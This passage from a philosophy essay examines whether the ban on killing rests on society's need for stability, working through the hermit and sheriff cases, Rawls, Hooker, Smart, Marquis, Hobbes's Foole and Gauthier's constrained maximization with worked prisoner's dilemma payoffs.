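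Gaps in the sources are another difficulty. Curry and colleagues found moral approval of dividing disputed resources in only 9 of the 60 societies, but this does not show that the other 51 had no idea of fair shares. The researchers found more of the seven values in societies on which the archive held more paragraphs, so they rightly treat their figures as underestimates. But gaps can also hide counterexamples, since few observers would think to write that nobody minded when a slave died. The researchers did not formally code moral indifference, although they say they would have noticed any explicit case and found none.

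Finally, the societies are not independent of one another. Neighbouring peoples copy each other, and distant ones may share ancestors or have met the same missionaries, so sixty societies with the same rule do not count as sixty separate discoveries of it. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce the problem, though they accept that it remains to some extent.

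### Whether distance makes a harm less wrong

Ethnographies describe a group's rules, but experiments can show how its members judge particular acts. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 237 adults in five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, and in a Ukrainian village and urban California. Participants heard seven short stories about serious wrongs, such as a man beating his wife without provocation or cheating a stranger in a market, and rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again under each of three conditions: that a local authority had said it was "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

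Participants in all seven places tended to condemn the acts less severely when the acts were distant in time or space. The approval of an authority had a clear effect in four places. The Ukrainian villagers changed their ratings most and the Fijians least, with the Californians in between. Fessler and colleagues concluded that moral judgement is parochial, meaning it responds most strongly to what happens nearby. Their explanation is evolutionary: people gain little from condemning offenders they will never meet.

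Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. In every place and under every condition, 77 to 98 per cent of the judgements that an act was bad stayed that way. Most did not become milder at all. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that they had predicted weaker condemnation, not approval. They also pointed out that participants who became milder about faraway acts outnumbered those who became harsher by more than eleven to one.

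These results are compatible, since most people in all seven places thought that a serious wrong remained wrong in another society, and a minority cared somewhat less about it. That counts against the idea that people are indifferent to what happens outside their own group. Several of the stories had strangers as victims, and on average about 95 per cent of participants condemned the original acts. But none of the stories was about a killing, and they moved the whole event to another society rather than asking whether a member of one's own group may harm an outsider. A villager who disapproves of wife-beating in a distant society might still see nothing wrong with his own cousins raiding another group.

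### Common or necessary?

Even if every society on record has restricted the killing of its own members, a society might not need to do so to survive. Bloom doubts that people in any culture are indifferent to what happens to the corpse of someone they loved, but it would be odd to infer that a society would collapse if they were. The ban on killing might likewise be universal because people nearly everywhere love their relatives and friends, grieve for them and hate whoever killed them. They would probably condemn such killings whether or not society depended on it.

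Societies without the ban may also be rare in the record because they fell apart before anyone could describe them. But they would also be rare if societies could manage without the ban and human feelings led almost all of them to have one anyway. To separate these possibilities, we would need cases in which a group lost the rule, or largely stopped keeping it, while its other circumstances stayed the same. MacCormack mentions the Ik, an East African people whose society, according to the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, was dissolving as each person looked out for himself. But this happened during a long famine, which could have destroyed the society by itself.

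Very violent societies that held together are more informative. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft studied the Gebusi, a people of about 450 in the rainforest of Papua New Guinea. In *Reconsidering Violence in Simple Human Societies* (1987), he estimated that nearly a third of adult deaths over about forty years had been homicides. Most of the victims were Gebusi accused of causing a death by sorcery. Adults facing such odds could hardly feel as safe as Rachels and Rachels think social life requires, but they still lived, ate and held feasts together.

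The Gebusi had a ban on killing. They believed that the people they killed were murderers, and they were enforcing the ban by terrible means on false evidence. So they are not a counterexample to the claim that every society needs some such rule, but they show that a society can last a long time when the rule protects its members very poorly. Feuding societies are similar in this respect. One account of Montenegro, which Alfano and colleagues quote, describes tribesmen who badly wanted a feud to end but deeply respected a clan that kept trying to even the score. A defender of Rachels's argument can reasonably say that people must be able to predict roughly who may kill whom, and for what, but this requires much less than a general prohibition on murder.

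MacCormack suggests how an argument from survival might be extended to outsiders. Once groups are in regular contact, he says, they too must avoid indiscriminate killing and share resources more or less equally, or in the long run "one or perhaps both groups will break up". This gives neighbouring peoples of similar strength a good reason to make peace. But if only one group would break up, the stronger has less to fear and may even expect to gain from the other's land. The argument also gives no reason to spare a foreigner travelling alone, whose people are too far away to find out or retaliate.

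## From a useful rule to a wrong act

Suppose that every society did need a ban on killing, and that the ban had to protect everyone, including the foreigner travelling alone. A single killing may still do no damage to the society that needs the rule, so the need might not explain why a particular killer does wrong. The objection has five steps:

1. Suppose that killing is wrong because it endangers society.
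2. Then a killing that does not endanger society is not wrong for that reason.
3. Some killings do not endanger society.
4. These killings seem just as wrong as others, and they seem wrong because of what the killer does to the victim.
5. So danger to society does not explain why they are wrong, and it is probably not the main reason why other killings are wrong either.

The second step allows that a killing can be wrong for more than one reason. A murder in a crowded market frightens everyone who hears of it, and that fear may make it worse. But if a secret murder is nearly as bad, it must share most of what makes the public one wrong.

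### A hermit and a sheriff

Imagine a hermit who lives alone in a forest, has no living relatives, and trades with nobody. A walker kills him for a silver cup, buries the body, tells no one, and never kills again. Nobody finds the grave. People in the nearby towns are as safe as before, feel just as safe, and respect the ban on killing as much as they ever did.

In 1957 the philosopher H. J. McCloskey described a case in which a killing seems to protect society. J. J. C. Smart, a leading utilitarian, retells it in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). The sheriff of a small town can prevent riots that will kill hundreds of people only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. If killing is wrong because it endangers society, it is hard to see what is wrong with this execution, and the sheriff may even have a duty to go ahead with it.

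McCloskey's target was utilitarianism, the view that right and wrong depend on the total happiness or well-being of everyone affected. Unlike someone who cares only about the survival of society, a utilitarian counts the hermit's lost years as a loss and so has a plain reason to condemn the walker. In the sheriff's town, utilitarianism and the stability-based justification support the same act, because a riot is bad for both happiness and order. Utilitarians have worked out the replies in the most detail, and defenders of the stability-based justification can borrow most of them.

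### Justifying the rule and not the act

Perhaps the objection goes wrong by asking what each killing does to society. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, distinguishes between justifying a practice and justifying an action under it. He imagines a boy asking his father why J went to jail. The father says that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father will talk about protecting good people from bad ones and being able to sleep in peace. A judge deals with what J did, while a legislator considers what good prisons do.

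Rawls uses this distinction to answer an earlier version of the sheriff case. E. F. Carritt had objected in 1947 that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man to stop a wave of cruel crimes if everyone believed he was guilty. Rawls asks who would have the authority to decide this. He imagines an institution called "telishment", in which senior judges may arrange the conviction of an innocent man during a crime wave after consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature. Nobody could easily check these officials. People would not know whether a convicted man had been punished or telished, whether to feel sorry for him, or whether they might be next. Rawls concludes that a utilitarian could hardly justify setting up telishment.

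This answers the sheriff well, as far as it goes. No sensible legislature would give sheriffs the power to frame people, and a sheriff who lacks that power cannot defend himself by saying framing this man was best on the whole. Rawls draws a comparison with a batter who asks for four strikes because four would be best on this occasion.

But Rawls leaves a gap when he says, in discussing promises, that utilitarians will want *every* practice to allow the defence that following it would have had extremely severe consequences. Hundreds of deaths are surely severe enough. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, also denies that moving from acts to rules helps. According to Smart, his reason is that an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one. Rawls is probably right that telishment would alarm people if any of them might be the victim, but it might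 not alarm the majority if only members of a despised minority were telished.

The hermit is a harder case for Rawls. His argument depends on some actions being possible only within a practice. Nobody can steal a base without the game of baseball, or punish a criminal without something like a legal system. But the walker could have killed the hermit even if no society had ever had a rule about killing. Rawls admits in his last footnote that, in his view, "relatively few actions of the moral life are defined by practices".

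Rawls's closest parallel to the hermit is a promise that a son makes to his dying father when nobody else is present, so that breaking it would not weaken anyone's faith in promises. He replies that if the practice of promising made an exception for such cases, dying people could no longer ask for promises they badly want. Similarly, a ban on killing that made an exception for undetectable murders would not protect people who live or travel alone. That is a good reason not to make the exception, but the son is also bound by having given his word, and the walker never promised the hermit anything.

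Rule-consequentialists don't need to appeal to practices. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains that, on their view, an act is wrong because the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if people generally internalized it, so that it shaped their motives and habits. A code's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability.

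Hooker argues that the best code would contain fairly simple prohibitions on attacking people, stealing, lying and breaking promises, because people are often ignorant of the consequences of their acts and biased in their own favour. If we knew that others would attack us whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, we would have to spend much of our time and money protecting ourselves. Complicated rules are also harder to teach. Such a code forbids killing the hermit, even if nobody finds out.

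Hooker's theory therefore gives the right answer about the hermit, but it may give the wrong one about the sheriff. His best code also requires people to prevent disasters. He says this rule overrides the others when they conflict, including the ban on physically hurting people. One of his examples of a disaster is a single death, so a riot that kills hundreds must count. It seems to follow that the sheriff should frame the man.

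Hooker could reply that people would stop trusting the courts if they knew that officials accepted such an exception, so the best code would contain a narrower one. This would fit his question, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ideal Code, Real World*, about how much confidence we would have in people who accepted highly qualified rules. But then we need to know how bad a disaster must be, and what people may do to prevent it. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* considers whether the rule is too vague and whether the vagueness matters. It would certainly matter in the sheriff's case, where it could leave unclear whether the rule protects the prisoner.

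### Rule worship

Anyone who justifies a rule by its usefulness has to explain why people should follow it when it isn't useful. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, raises this problem for utilitarians who judge rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. A rule that gives the best results in 99 per cent of cases is a good rule of thumb for people who are in a hurry or do not trust their own impartiality. But if somebody has worked out the consequences carefully and knows that breaking the rule this time will prevent avoidable misery, Smart thinks keeping it would be "superstitious rule-worship".

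Smart compares moral rules to a nautical almanac, whose tables a sailor uses to find his position. If the heavens were slightly irregular and the tables were right only 99 per cent of the time, a sailor with no time for long calculations would still be sensible to use them. But it would be absurd for him to calculate his position directly, find that the almanac was wrong, and steer by it anyway. Smart allows one exception, since a sailor who often miscalculates may do better to trust the tables.

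The charge of superstition is serious in the sheriff's case, because hundreds of people may die if he keeps the rule. But killing the hermit would end a life and prevent no misery, so Smart has no reason to call the walker superstitious for sparing him. In the hermit's case, the charge applies only to someone who thinks the ban on killing exists solely to keep society going, because that person would be following the rule where they believe it serves no purpose.

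Hooker answers that a rule-consequentialist need not start from a commitment to producing the best consequences. One can accept the theory because it fits our considered convictions about right and wrong better than its rivals do. This deals with the complaint that rule-consequentialists contradict themselves when they tell people to do less good than they could. But it does little to help the argument from survival, because that argument was supposed to show why killing is wrong without relying on our conviction that it is.

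Another answer is to separate the purpose of morality from the reasons people act on. According to Hooker, Susan Wolf regards morality as a practice whose point may be the greatest good of the greatest number, though nobody has to make this the point of their own life. David Copp thinks the purpose of morality is to enable the members of a society to live together with little conflict, meet their needs and cooperate. In *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted*, he argues that rule-consequentialism can escape Smart's charge if it rests on a view like this of morality's purpose.

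Copp's view is the closest of these to a stability-based justification, and it suggests a sensible way to separate two questions. If someone asks why it was wrong to kill the hermit, we can say that the walker took the life of a man who had done him no harm. If someone then asks why people should have a morality that treats this as a reason, we can point to what societies need. But a defender of the argument from survival who says this concedes the objection's main point, that danger to society is not what made the killing wrong. Hooker accepts this picture of morality but says it needs its own supporting argument.

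### Discovery and publicity

A simpler reply is that people might find out what the sheriff did and lose respect for the law, which might do even more harm than the riot. Smart says a utilitarian can usually give this reply in real cases like the sheriff's, but he concedes that McCloskey can change the story so that the sheriff has first-rate evidence that nobody will find out.

Hooker points out that even a small chance of discovery can make a serious offence not worth the risk, because the blame, loss of trust and punishment that follow are usually so severe. This gives the walker a reason to leave the hermit alone, but that reason weakens as he goes deeper into the forest and discovery becomes less likely, whereas murder is just as wrong when it is unlikely to be discovered.

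Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, objects that examples like the sheriff are often fanciful and lose much of their force as a result. He has a point about the sheriff, who has to be sure that there will be a riot, that an execution will stop it and that nobody will ever talk. We may well distrust our reactions to a story in which an official knows so much. But the hermit example is realistic, because people do sometimes kill someone whom nobody misses and get away with it.

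The public might be unable to live with a rule even if it never discovered the acts the rule allowed. Hooker thinks moral rules should be suitable as public rules, so that, in a phrase he borrows from Rawls, "general awareness of their universal acceptance would have desirable effects". A rule that allowed people to kill anyone whose death would go unnoticed would fail this test, even if nobody ever found a body, because most of us are sometimes alone and would be afraid.

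This is a better argument than the appeal to risk because it doesn't depend on whether the walker can hide the body. However, it protects the hermit only because other people can imagine being in his position. A rule that allowed killing people born with some rare condition would frighten hardly anyone else. The test also leaves open whether the walker, who is certain he won't be caught, has any selfish reason to obey the rule.

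### What sort of person could do it

Societies also depend on people's habits and feelings. Smart says we would probably dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to frame an innocent person, even to save hundreds. His toughness would make him dangerous if he were ever tempted to act selfishly. Smart thinks a utilitarian might therefore prefer to be too squeamish to do the right utilitarian act in such a case, and to live among equally squeamish people.

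Secret acts can change a person's character as well. Smart imagines promising a dying friend on a desert island that he will give the friend's money to a jockey club. After his rescue, he decides a hospital could make better use of it. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it will not weaken people's faith in promises. But it will slightly weaken his own habit of keeping them, and he will have to lie whenever someone asks what his friend wanted. The walker might find a second murder easier than the first. A society has good reason to raise children who could not bring themselves to kill a hermit for a cup.

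But the walker might never hurt anyone again, or he might die of a heart attack on the way home. His act would then have no effect on his later conduct, but it still seems wrong. The philosopher Don Marquis noticed another problem in a 1989 article on abortion. If killing brutalizes the killer, it does so by getting him used to something hideous, so the brutalization cannot be what makes the act hideous.

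Smart distinguishes between judging an act and deciding whether to praise it. He describes a man who dives into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and saves a drowning stranger, who turns out to be Hitler. Smart thinks that saving Hitler was wrong but that we should praise the rescuer, because we want people to be brave and kind. *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* (Card, 2007) makes a similar distinction about a judicial official. The official with the best character may be unable to kill an innocent person even when that would be best overall, but whether the killing would be right is a separate question. The appeal to character therefore gives us a reason to fear and condemn the walker, but it doesn't show that he acted wrongly when he killed the hermit.

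### Accepting the verdict

In the end, Smart accepts that McCloskey's sheriff, if he ever existed, ought to frame the innocent man. McCloskey had written that, as far as he knew, Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian who was "happy" to say this. Smart objects to the word "happy". He hopes such a case will never arise, but he thinks the opposite verdict is also unpalatable, because it means letting hundreds of people die painfully. He is unsure whether we should correct our principles to fit our feelings about particular cases or the other way round. He thinks our horror at the sheriff may come from childhood conditioning, but he admits that our approval of utilitarianism may too.

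This is an honest position, and the hundreds of lives at stake give a reason to hold it beyond loyalty to a theory. A person who bases the ban on killing entirely on society's survival has a much weaker defense in the hermit's case. Accepting the verdict there means saying that the walker did nothing wrong, even though he gained only a silver cup by killing the hermit. It is more reasonable to accept that the argument from survival supports the rule, but that something else makes the killing wrong.

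### Hobbes on the innocent subject

Hobbes discusses rulers killing innocent people in two chapters of *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 28, *Of Punishments and Rewards*, he says that all punishment of innocent subjects is against the law of nature, his term for the rules that reason recommends to people who want to live in peace. He gives three reasons. People who take revenge should look only to future good, and "there can arrive no good to the commonwealth by punishing the innocent". Subjects gave the sovereign power in return for protection, so punishing an obedient subject is ungrateful. Punishing the innocent also violates equity, which requires an equal distribution of justice.

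McCloskey's sheriff directly challenges the first reason, because in that case punishing an innocent man *does* bring the commonwealth some good. The other two reasons do not depend on the results, so they would still make it wrong for a sovereign to stop the riot by having the man executed. But Hobbes limits them to subjects. He says that harming an innocent person who is not a subject breaks no law of nature if it benefits the commonwealth and violates no earlier agreement.

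Hobbes holds that even an innocent subject has no complaint against the sovereign. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he considers the biblical King David, who arranged for his soldier Uriah to die in battle. Hobbes agrees that David acted against the law of nature but says that "it was not an injury to Uriah, but to God", where "injury" means an injustice done to someone. Uriah had himself given David the right to kill him, because each subject has authorized everything the sovereign does. David did injure God, because he was still God's subject and broke God's law.

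Hobbes thinks that no one can give up the right to defend his own body, so a subject such as Uriah may resist the people the sovereign sends to kill him. But nobody else may take up arms against the sovereign to protect him, even if he is innocent. Despite Uriah's right to resist, Hobbes holds that David does him no injustice by having him killed.

Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, a commentary for students, describes Hobbes as "deeply conflicted" about harming the innocent. The two chapters are formally consistent, because an act can break the law of nature without being an injustice to the person it harms. Still, it is odd to call the killing ungrateful while denying that it wrongs the man to whom the sovereign owed gratitude. Schrock (2012), in *King David and Uriah the Hittite*, argues that Hobbes relies on God to punish wicked sovereigns and so frees them from answering to their subjects.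 A reader who does not share Hobbes's belief in God would have to accept that the killing is wrongful even though it wrongs nobody.

### What the victim loses

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams thought that philosophers should begin by asking "do you really accept utilitarianism's way of looking at the question?" rather than whether we agree with its answers. We can ask the same about appeals to rules and social needs. Hooker's theory condemns the walker, but to find out why, we have to compare how whole populations would fare under different codes, whereas most people would begin with the man in the hut.

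Marquis argues that killing is wrong mainly because it deprives victims of the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up their future. He rejects the idea that killing is wrong because of the loss to friends and relatives, partly because this would not explain why it is wrong to kill hermits. On his account, it makes no difference whether anyone discovers the killing, since the hermit loses the same future either way.

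The sheriff's victim loses his future too, but so would the hundreds of people who would die in the riot. Marquis's account explains why each of these deaths is bad, but it doesn't rule out killing one person to save many. We need another principle for that, such as a right not to be killed that the sheriff must respect even when violating it would save more lives. Some consequentialists try to get a similar result by saying that an agent should regard one killing of his own as worse than two killings by other people. Hooker is not persuaded, because he cannot see why one's own bad act should be worse than two equally bad acts by others.

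Marquis also has trouble explaining why it is wrong for a stranger to smother the dying traveller in the night. If she had only an hour to live, she lost very little of her future, but most people would think it a serious wrong to kill her. It seems better to say that the stranger treated her life as his to dispose of, as he would have however long she had left. People who explain the wrong this way often appeal to respect for a person's will, and then they have to explain why it is wrong to kill a newborn, who has no view about whether to go on living. Scanlon asks instead whether the killer could justify the act to the person he kills. A simple ban on killing avoids the need to work out how much each victim lost, which is one reason a society might prefer one.

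## How a bargain among self-interested people forbids killing

The walker who killed the hermit could agree that society needs a ban on killing and still ask why he should obey it. Contractarians try to answer him by showing that his own interests give him reason both to agree to the ban and to obey it. Gauthier, in a phrase that Moehler quotes, wanted to derive morality as a "rational constraint from the non-moral premisses of rational choice". If Gauthier succeeded, even someone with no moral beliefs would have to accept the result.

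### Hobbes's state of nature

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes starts from the rough equality between people that Hart also relied on. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. People of roughly equal ability also have equal hopes of getting what they want, so when two people want something that only one can have, they become enemies.

Hobbes finds three causes of conflict in human nature. Competition makes people attack for gain, and glory makes them fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". The third, "diffidence", or distrust, can make even peaceable people dangerous. A farmer who would be content with his own fields knows that some of his neighbours enjoy conquest and will grow stronger if he waits. Hobbes thinks the farmer's most reasonable way to protect himself is to strike first, and his neighbours can reason the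 same way about him.

People with no common power to keep them in awe therefore live in a state of war, even when they are not fighting. Hobbes compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Nobody farms, builds or sails without being able to count on keeping the results, and everyone lives in fear of a violent death.

Hobbes did not believe the whole world had ever been like this. His examples were civil wars and kings, who watch each other across their frontiers like gladiators. He also asked doubtful readers why they locked their doors at night, and their chests even against their own servants and children, when laws and officers protected them. His claim that many peoples in America lived in this condition is much less convincing, given MacCormack's findings about societies without a central government.

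In the state of nature, nobody does wrong by killing. Each person has a right to use his own power as he thinks best to preserve his life. Since anything might help with this, Hobbes concludes that everyone has a right to everything, "even to one anothers body". This right only means that a person does no wrong by exercising it. It puts no duty on anyone else, so you may kill me first even though I have a right to kill you.

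### Why both attack

Philosophers often represent Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma. Mintoff (1993) does so as an illustration in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*. Suppose you and another person must each decide whether to forbear or attack, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers show how much each of you values each outcome, with your own value first.

| | The other forbears | The other attacks |
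|---|---|---|
| **You forbear** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other person forbears, you get 4 by attacking and 3 by forbearing. If he attacks, you get 1 by attacking and 0 by forbearing. Whatever he does, you do better by attacking, and the same is true for him. So you both attack and get 1 each, although you could have had 3 each by forbearing. Neither of you has made a mistake in reasoning, yet as Mintoff points out, a group of irrational people who gave up the use of force would do much better. Promising to forbear would not help, because each of you would still gain by breaking the promise.

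Distrust can lead to the same result even between people who would not enjoy exploiting anyone. Suppose each values attacking an unsuspecting neighbour at only 2, and the other numbers stay the same. Each would then rather forbear if the other did. If *x* is the chance that the other forbears, forbearing is worth 3*x* and attacking is worth *x* + 1, so forbearing is better only if *x* is more than one half. Two people who both wanted peace would fight if each thought the other would probably attack. They need reassurance, whereas the people in the table need a reason not to take advantage of each other.

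### The laws of nature and the sovereign

Hobbes argues that people can use reason to escape the state of war. His first law of nature is that they should seek peace as far as they have any hope of getting it, and otherwise defend themselves by any means they can. The second is that each person should be willing, when others are too, to give up his right to everything and be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. Each person thus gives up the right to kill the others on condition that they give up the right to kill him. No law of nature requires anyone to disarm alone, since that would only make him prey to the others.

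Hobbes's third law requires people to keep their covenants, agreements that rely on trust because at least one party will perform later. But in the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion voids such an agreement, because whoever performs first puts himself at the other's mercy. Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". People must therefore agree, each with every other, to authorize one person or assembly to act for them all and to punish those who break the peace.

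In the game, the sovereign penalizes anyone who attacks. Any penalty greater than 1 makes forbearing the better choice, whatever the other person does. This fits Hobbes's requirement that the punishment be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenant. But a rational attacker also considers his chance of escaping. If the sovereign catches only one attacker in ten, the penalty has to be greater than 10, and no penalty will deter someone who is certain he won't be caught.

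Hobbes also has an unusual view of whom a violent criminal wrongs. He distinguishes the person who suffers damage from the person who suffers an injury, by which he means the one the wrongdoer had a covenant with. He says private people may forgive one another's debts, but not robberies or other violence, because these are injuries to "the person of the Commonwealth". So the state, more than the victim, seems to have the complaint against a murderer.

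### The Foole

Hobbes knew that a self-interested person might make the bargain and then break it. He attributes this challenge to a "Foole", who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that breaking them may be called injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially if it would make a man powerful enough to ignore what others said or did. One of his examples is an heir who kills his father, the king, to get the crown.

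Hobbes replies that we should judge an action by what the person could foresee. A man who stakes all his savings on a lottery ticket has acted foolishly, even if he wins. Hobbes adds that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. Anyone who declares it reasonable to deceive his allies can join a society only if the others misjudge him, and he can't count on that. The heir, too, cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to get the crown the same way.

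Hobbes's reply gives most people who are thinking of murder a good reason not to commit it, but the Foole may keep his view to himself. Hobbes treats breaking a covenant as a declaration that one thinks it reasonable to do so, but the walker who buried the hermit declared nothing to anyone. Like the warning that secrets may come out, Hobbes's reply shows only that injustice is usually an unwise risk.

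The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes another reason to cooperate. When people play the game repeatedly, they can reward or punish each other for earlier moves, so someone who cheats may lose more in later rounds than he gained at first. This explains why regular trading partners are honest better than it explains why people don't kill, because a murder victim can't punish the killer. Someone else has to do it, and they have to know who the killer is.

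### Becoming someone who keeps agreements

The Foole had asked which act would be to his advantage on a particular occasion. Gauthier took up his challenge in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by asking instead what sort of person it is best to be. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever he expects to be best for himself. A constrained maximizer is willing to do her part in a joint plan if everyone following it would leave her no worse off than everyone acting alone, and would give her roughly what a rational bargain would. She actually does her part only if she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated, given how likely the others are to do theirs.

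A constrained maximizer will therefore attack when she expects others to attack her. But when she meets another constrained maximizer, she does not attack, even though attacking would get her 4. Gauthier thinks this disposition benefits her because other people can partly detect it. They make peace with people they trust and avoid straightforward maximizers, who then have fewer chances to cheat.

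How well constraint pays depends on how well people can read one another. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) quotes Gauthier's general condition, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose that exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual non-cooperation 1/3, and being the victim 0. Then let:

- *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population
- *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate
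- *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one will manage to exploit her

Everyone gets at least 1/3 unless somebody exploits them. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 whenever she cooperates with someone like herself, which happens with probability *rp*. She loses 1/3 whenever a straightforward maximizer exploits her, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Her expected payoff is therefore:

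1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

A straightforward maximizer gains an extra 2/3 whenever he exploits somebody, which happens with probability *rq*. His expected payoff is:

1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The constrained maximizer does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Rearranging this gives:

*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*

If half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 3, so a constrained maximizer must be more than three times as likely to cooperate when she meets her own kind as to be exploited when she meets the other kind. For example, if *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, she can expect a payoff of 0.45, and an unconstrained maximizer can expect 0.40. But if only one person in ten is constrained, the ratio must be more than 11, and with the same *p* and *q* she does worse than he does. The required ratio is never less than 2. If people could not tell the two kinds apart at all, *p*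 and *q* would be equal and constraint would never be advantageous.

The required ratio also depends on how much people gain from peace. If peace is worth 0.9 and a wary stand-off 0.8, the ratio rises to 10 when half the population is constrained. People who would gain little from trusting each other, and could die if they misjudged somebody, need to be very good judges of character. They would be sensible to keep Hobbes's sovereign as well.

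*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) provides some support for the idea that people think others can read them. In experiments, people often cooperate even when they would make more money by not cooperating. The paper reproduces many of these patterns by assuming that players think others may detect a decision to cheat, for example by sensing guilt. This suggests that people may cooperate more if they think others can read them, but it does not show that people can reliably recognise someone who is willing to kill them.

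Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument works only for one person joining a population of people who simply follow rules. The calculation treats *r* as fixed, but if everyone is choosing what sort of person to be, their choices determine *r*. In a population of only straightforward maximizers, the first person to become constrained has nobody to cooperate with and can only lose. So even if the argument gives people a reason to stay constrained once many others are, it doesn't explain how that many self-interested people would become constrained in the first place.

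Critics also doubt that it is always rational to act on a disposition that is rational to have. A shopkeeper may suffer fewer robberies if he is the sort of man who chases thieves whatever the danger, but when an armed thief runs off, chasing him may be stupid. The walker may have gained years of other people's trust by being a constrained maximizer, but when he is alone with the hermit, he can ask why he should restrain himself now. Gauthier answers that if it is rational to adopt the disposition, it is rational to act on it. This is better than Hobbes's answer because it rules out the killing even if nobody will find out, provided that the hermit would have shown the same restraint. But the Foole can still say that he gains most by being trustworthy until betrayal would benefit him more.

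### What the parties would agree to

A contractarian also has to show which rules people would accept. In 1986, Gauthier proposed "minimax relative concession". A party's relative concession is the fraction it gives up of the most it could hope to gain from an agreement. The parties should choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the best rule you could hope for would let you attack on two occasions out of three while the other person never attacked. You would get 3⅔ on average and he would get 1, which is what he would get without any agreement, so he would refuse anything worse. If neither of you attacks, you each get 3. Each of you has then given up ⅔ out of a possible gain of 2⅔, which is a quarter of it. Any other efficient rule makes one of you give up more than a quarter, so the principle selects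 a ban on attacking that applies equally to both of you.

The result also depends on where the bargaining starts. If people can use threats, a raider can demand payment for leaving his neighbours alone. Rawls described the outcome as "to each according to his threat advantage", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on contractarianism quotes. Hobbes accepted such agreements. He thought a prisoner in the state of nature who promised a ransom for his life was bound to pay it.

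Gauthier rules out gains from threats by adapting an idea of John Locke's. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning 1990) quotes Gauthier's "Lockean proviso", which forbids people to make others worse off unless they must to avoid becoming worse off themselves. It does not require anyone to make others better off. Gauthier measures how I affect you by comparing your situation with what it would have been without me. A raider who stops stealing from a farmer only restores what the farmer would have had without him, so he has no benefit to offer in a bargain.

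Killing somebody for gain plainly violates the proviso. The proviso even seems to forbid what Dudley did in the lifeboat. Dudley would still have been starving if Parker had never been aboard, so sparing Parker would not have made him worse off by this standard. This protects Parker in a way that Hart's argument from survival could not. But the proviso applies before the parties begin to bargain, so much of the ban on killing now comes from the starting point rather than the agreement.

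According to the encyclopedia entry, if contractarians rely on moral rules to make the bargain fair, the agreement seems to add little to the justification, but without such rules the strong may dictate the terms. Gauthier replies that people will not willingly keep terms that others have forced on them, so anyone who wants lasting cooperation has reason to begin fairly. This is a good reason for a raider who needs his neighbours' willing help, but one who can live comfortably by threatening them may prefer to go on doing so.

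Gauthier also assumes that the parties take no interest in one another's interests. He does not think real people are like this, but the assumption keeps the bargain from taking advantage of those who might accept bad terms for the sake of people they care about. The entry reports Donald Hubin's objection that real people do care about each other, so they may not want to keep an agreement designed for people who don't.

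In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), Gauthier gave up the idea that the parties are bargaining. According to the entry, he now thought of rational people as cooperators who look for a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual attack fails this test because both parties could move from 1 to 3. But the outcome in which one party attacks while the other forbears is also Pareto-optimal, since any change would make the attacker worse off. Gauthier therefore added a principle of "maximin proportionate gain". The parties measure each party's gain from cooperation as a fraction of the most that party could have gained, and choose the outcome in which the smallest fraction is as large as possible.

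In the game, each party gets three-quarters of its possible gain by forbearing, and so concedes a quarter. The old and new principles therefore lead to the same rule, given the same starting point and maximum gains. The important change is in what Gauthier counts as rational. His cooperators are still self-interested, but they do not want to leave possible benefits unused. This makes it easier to explain why they keep the agreement, but the Foole will ask why he should accept this account of rationality in place of his own.

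### Whatever caused the war may also break the peace

Jean Hampton raised a dilemma for Hobbes that also threatens later contractarians. As the encyclopedia entry summarizes it, if passions such as greed and fear cause the war in the state of nature, people will still have these passions after they make the contract, and will break it. If the reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma causes the war, the same reasoning will lead them to break the contract too.

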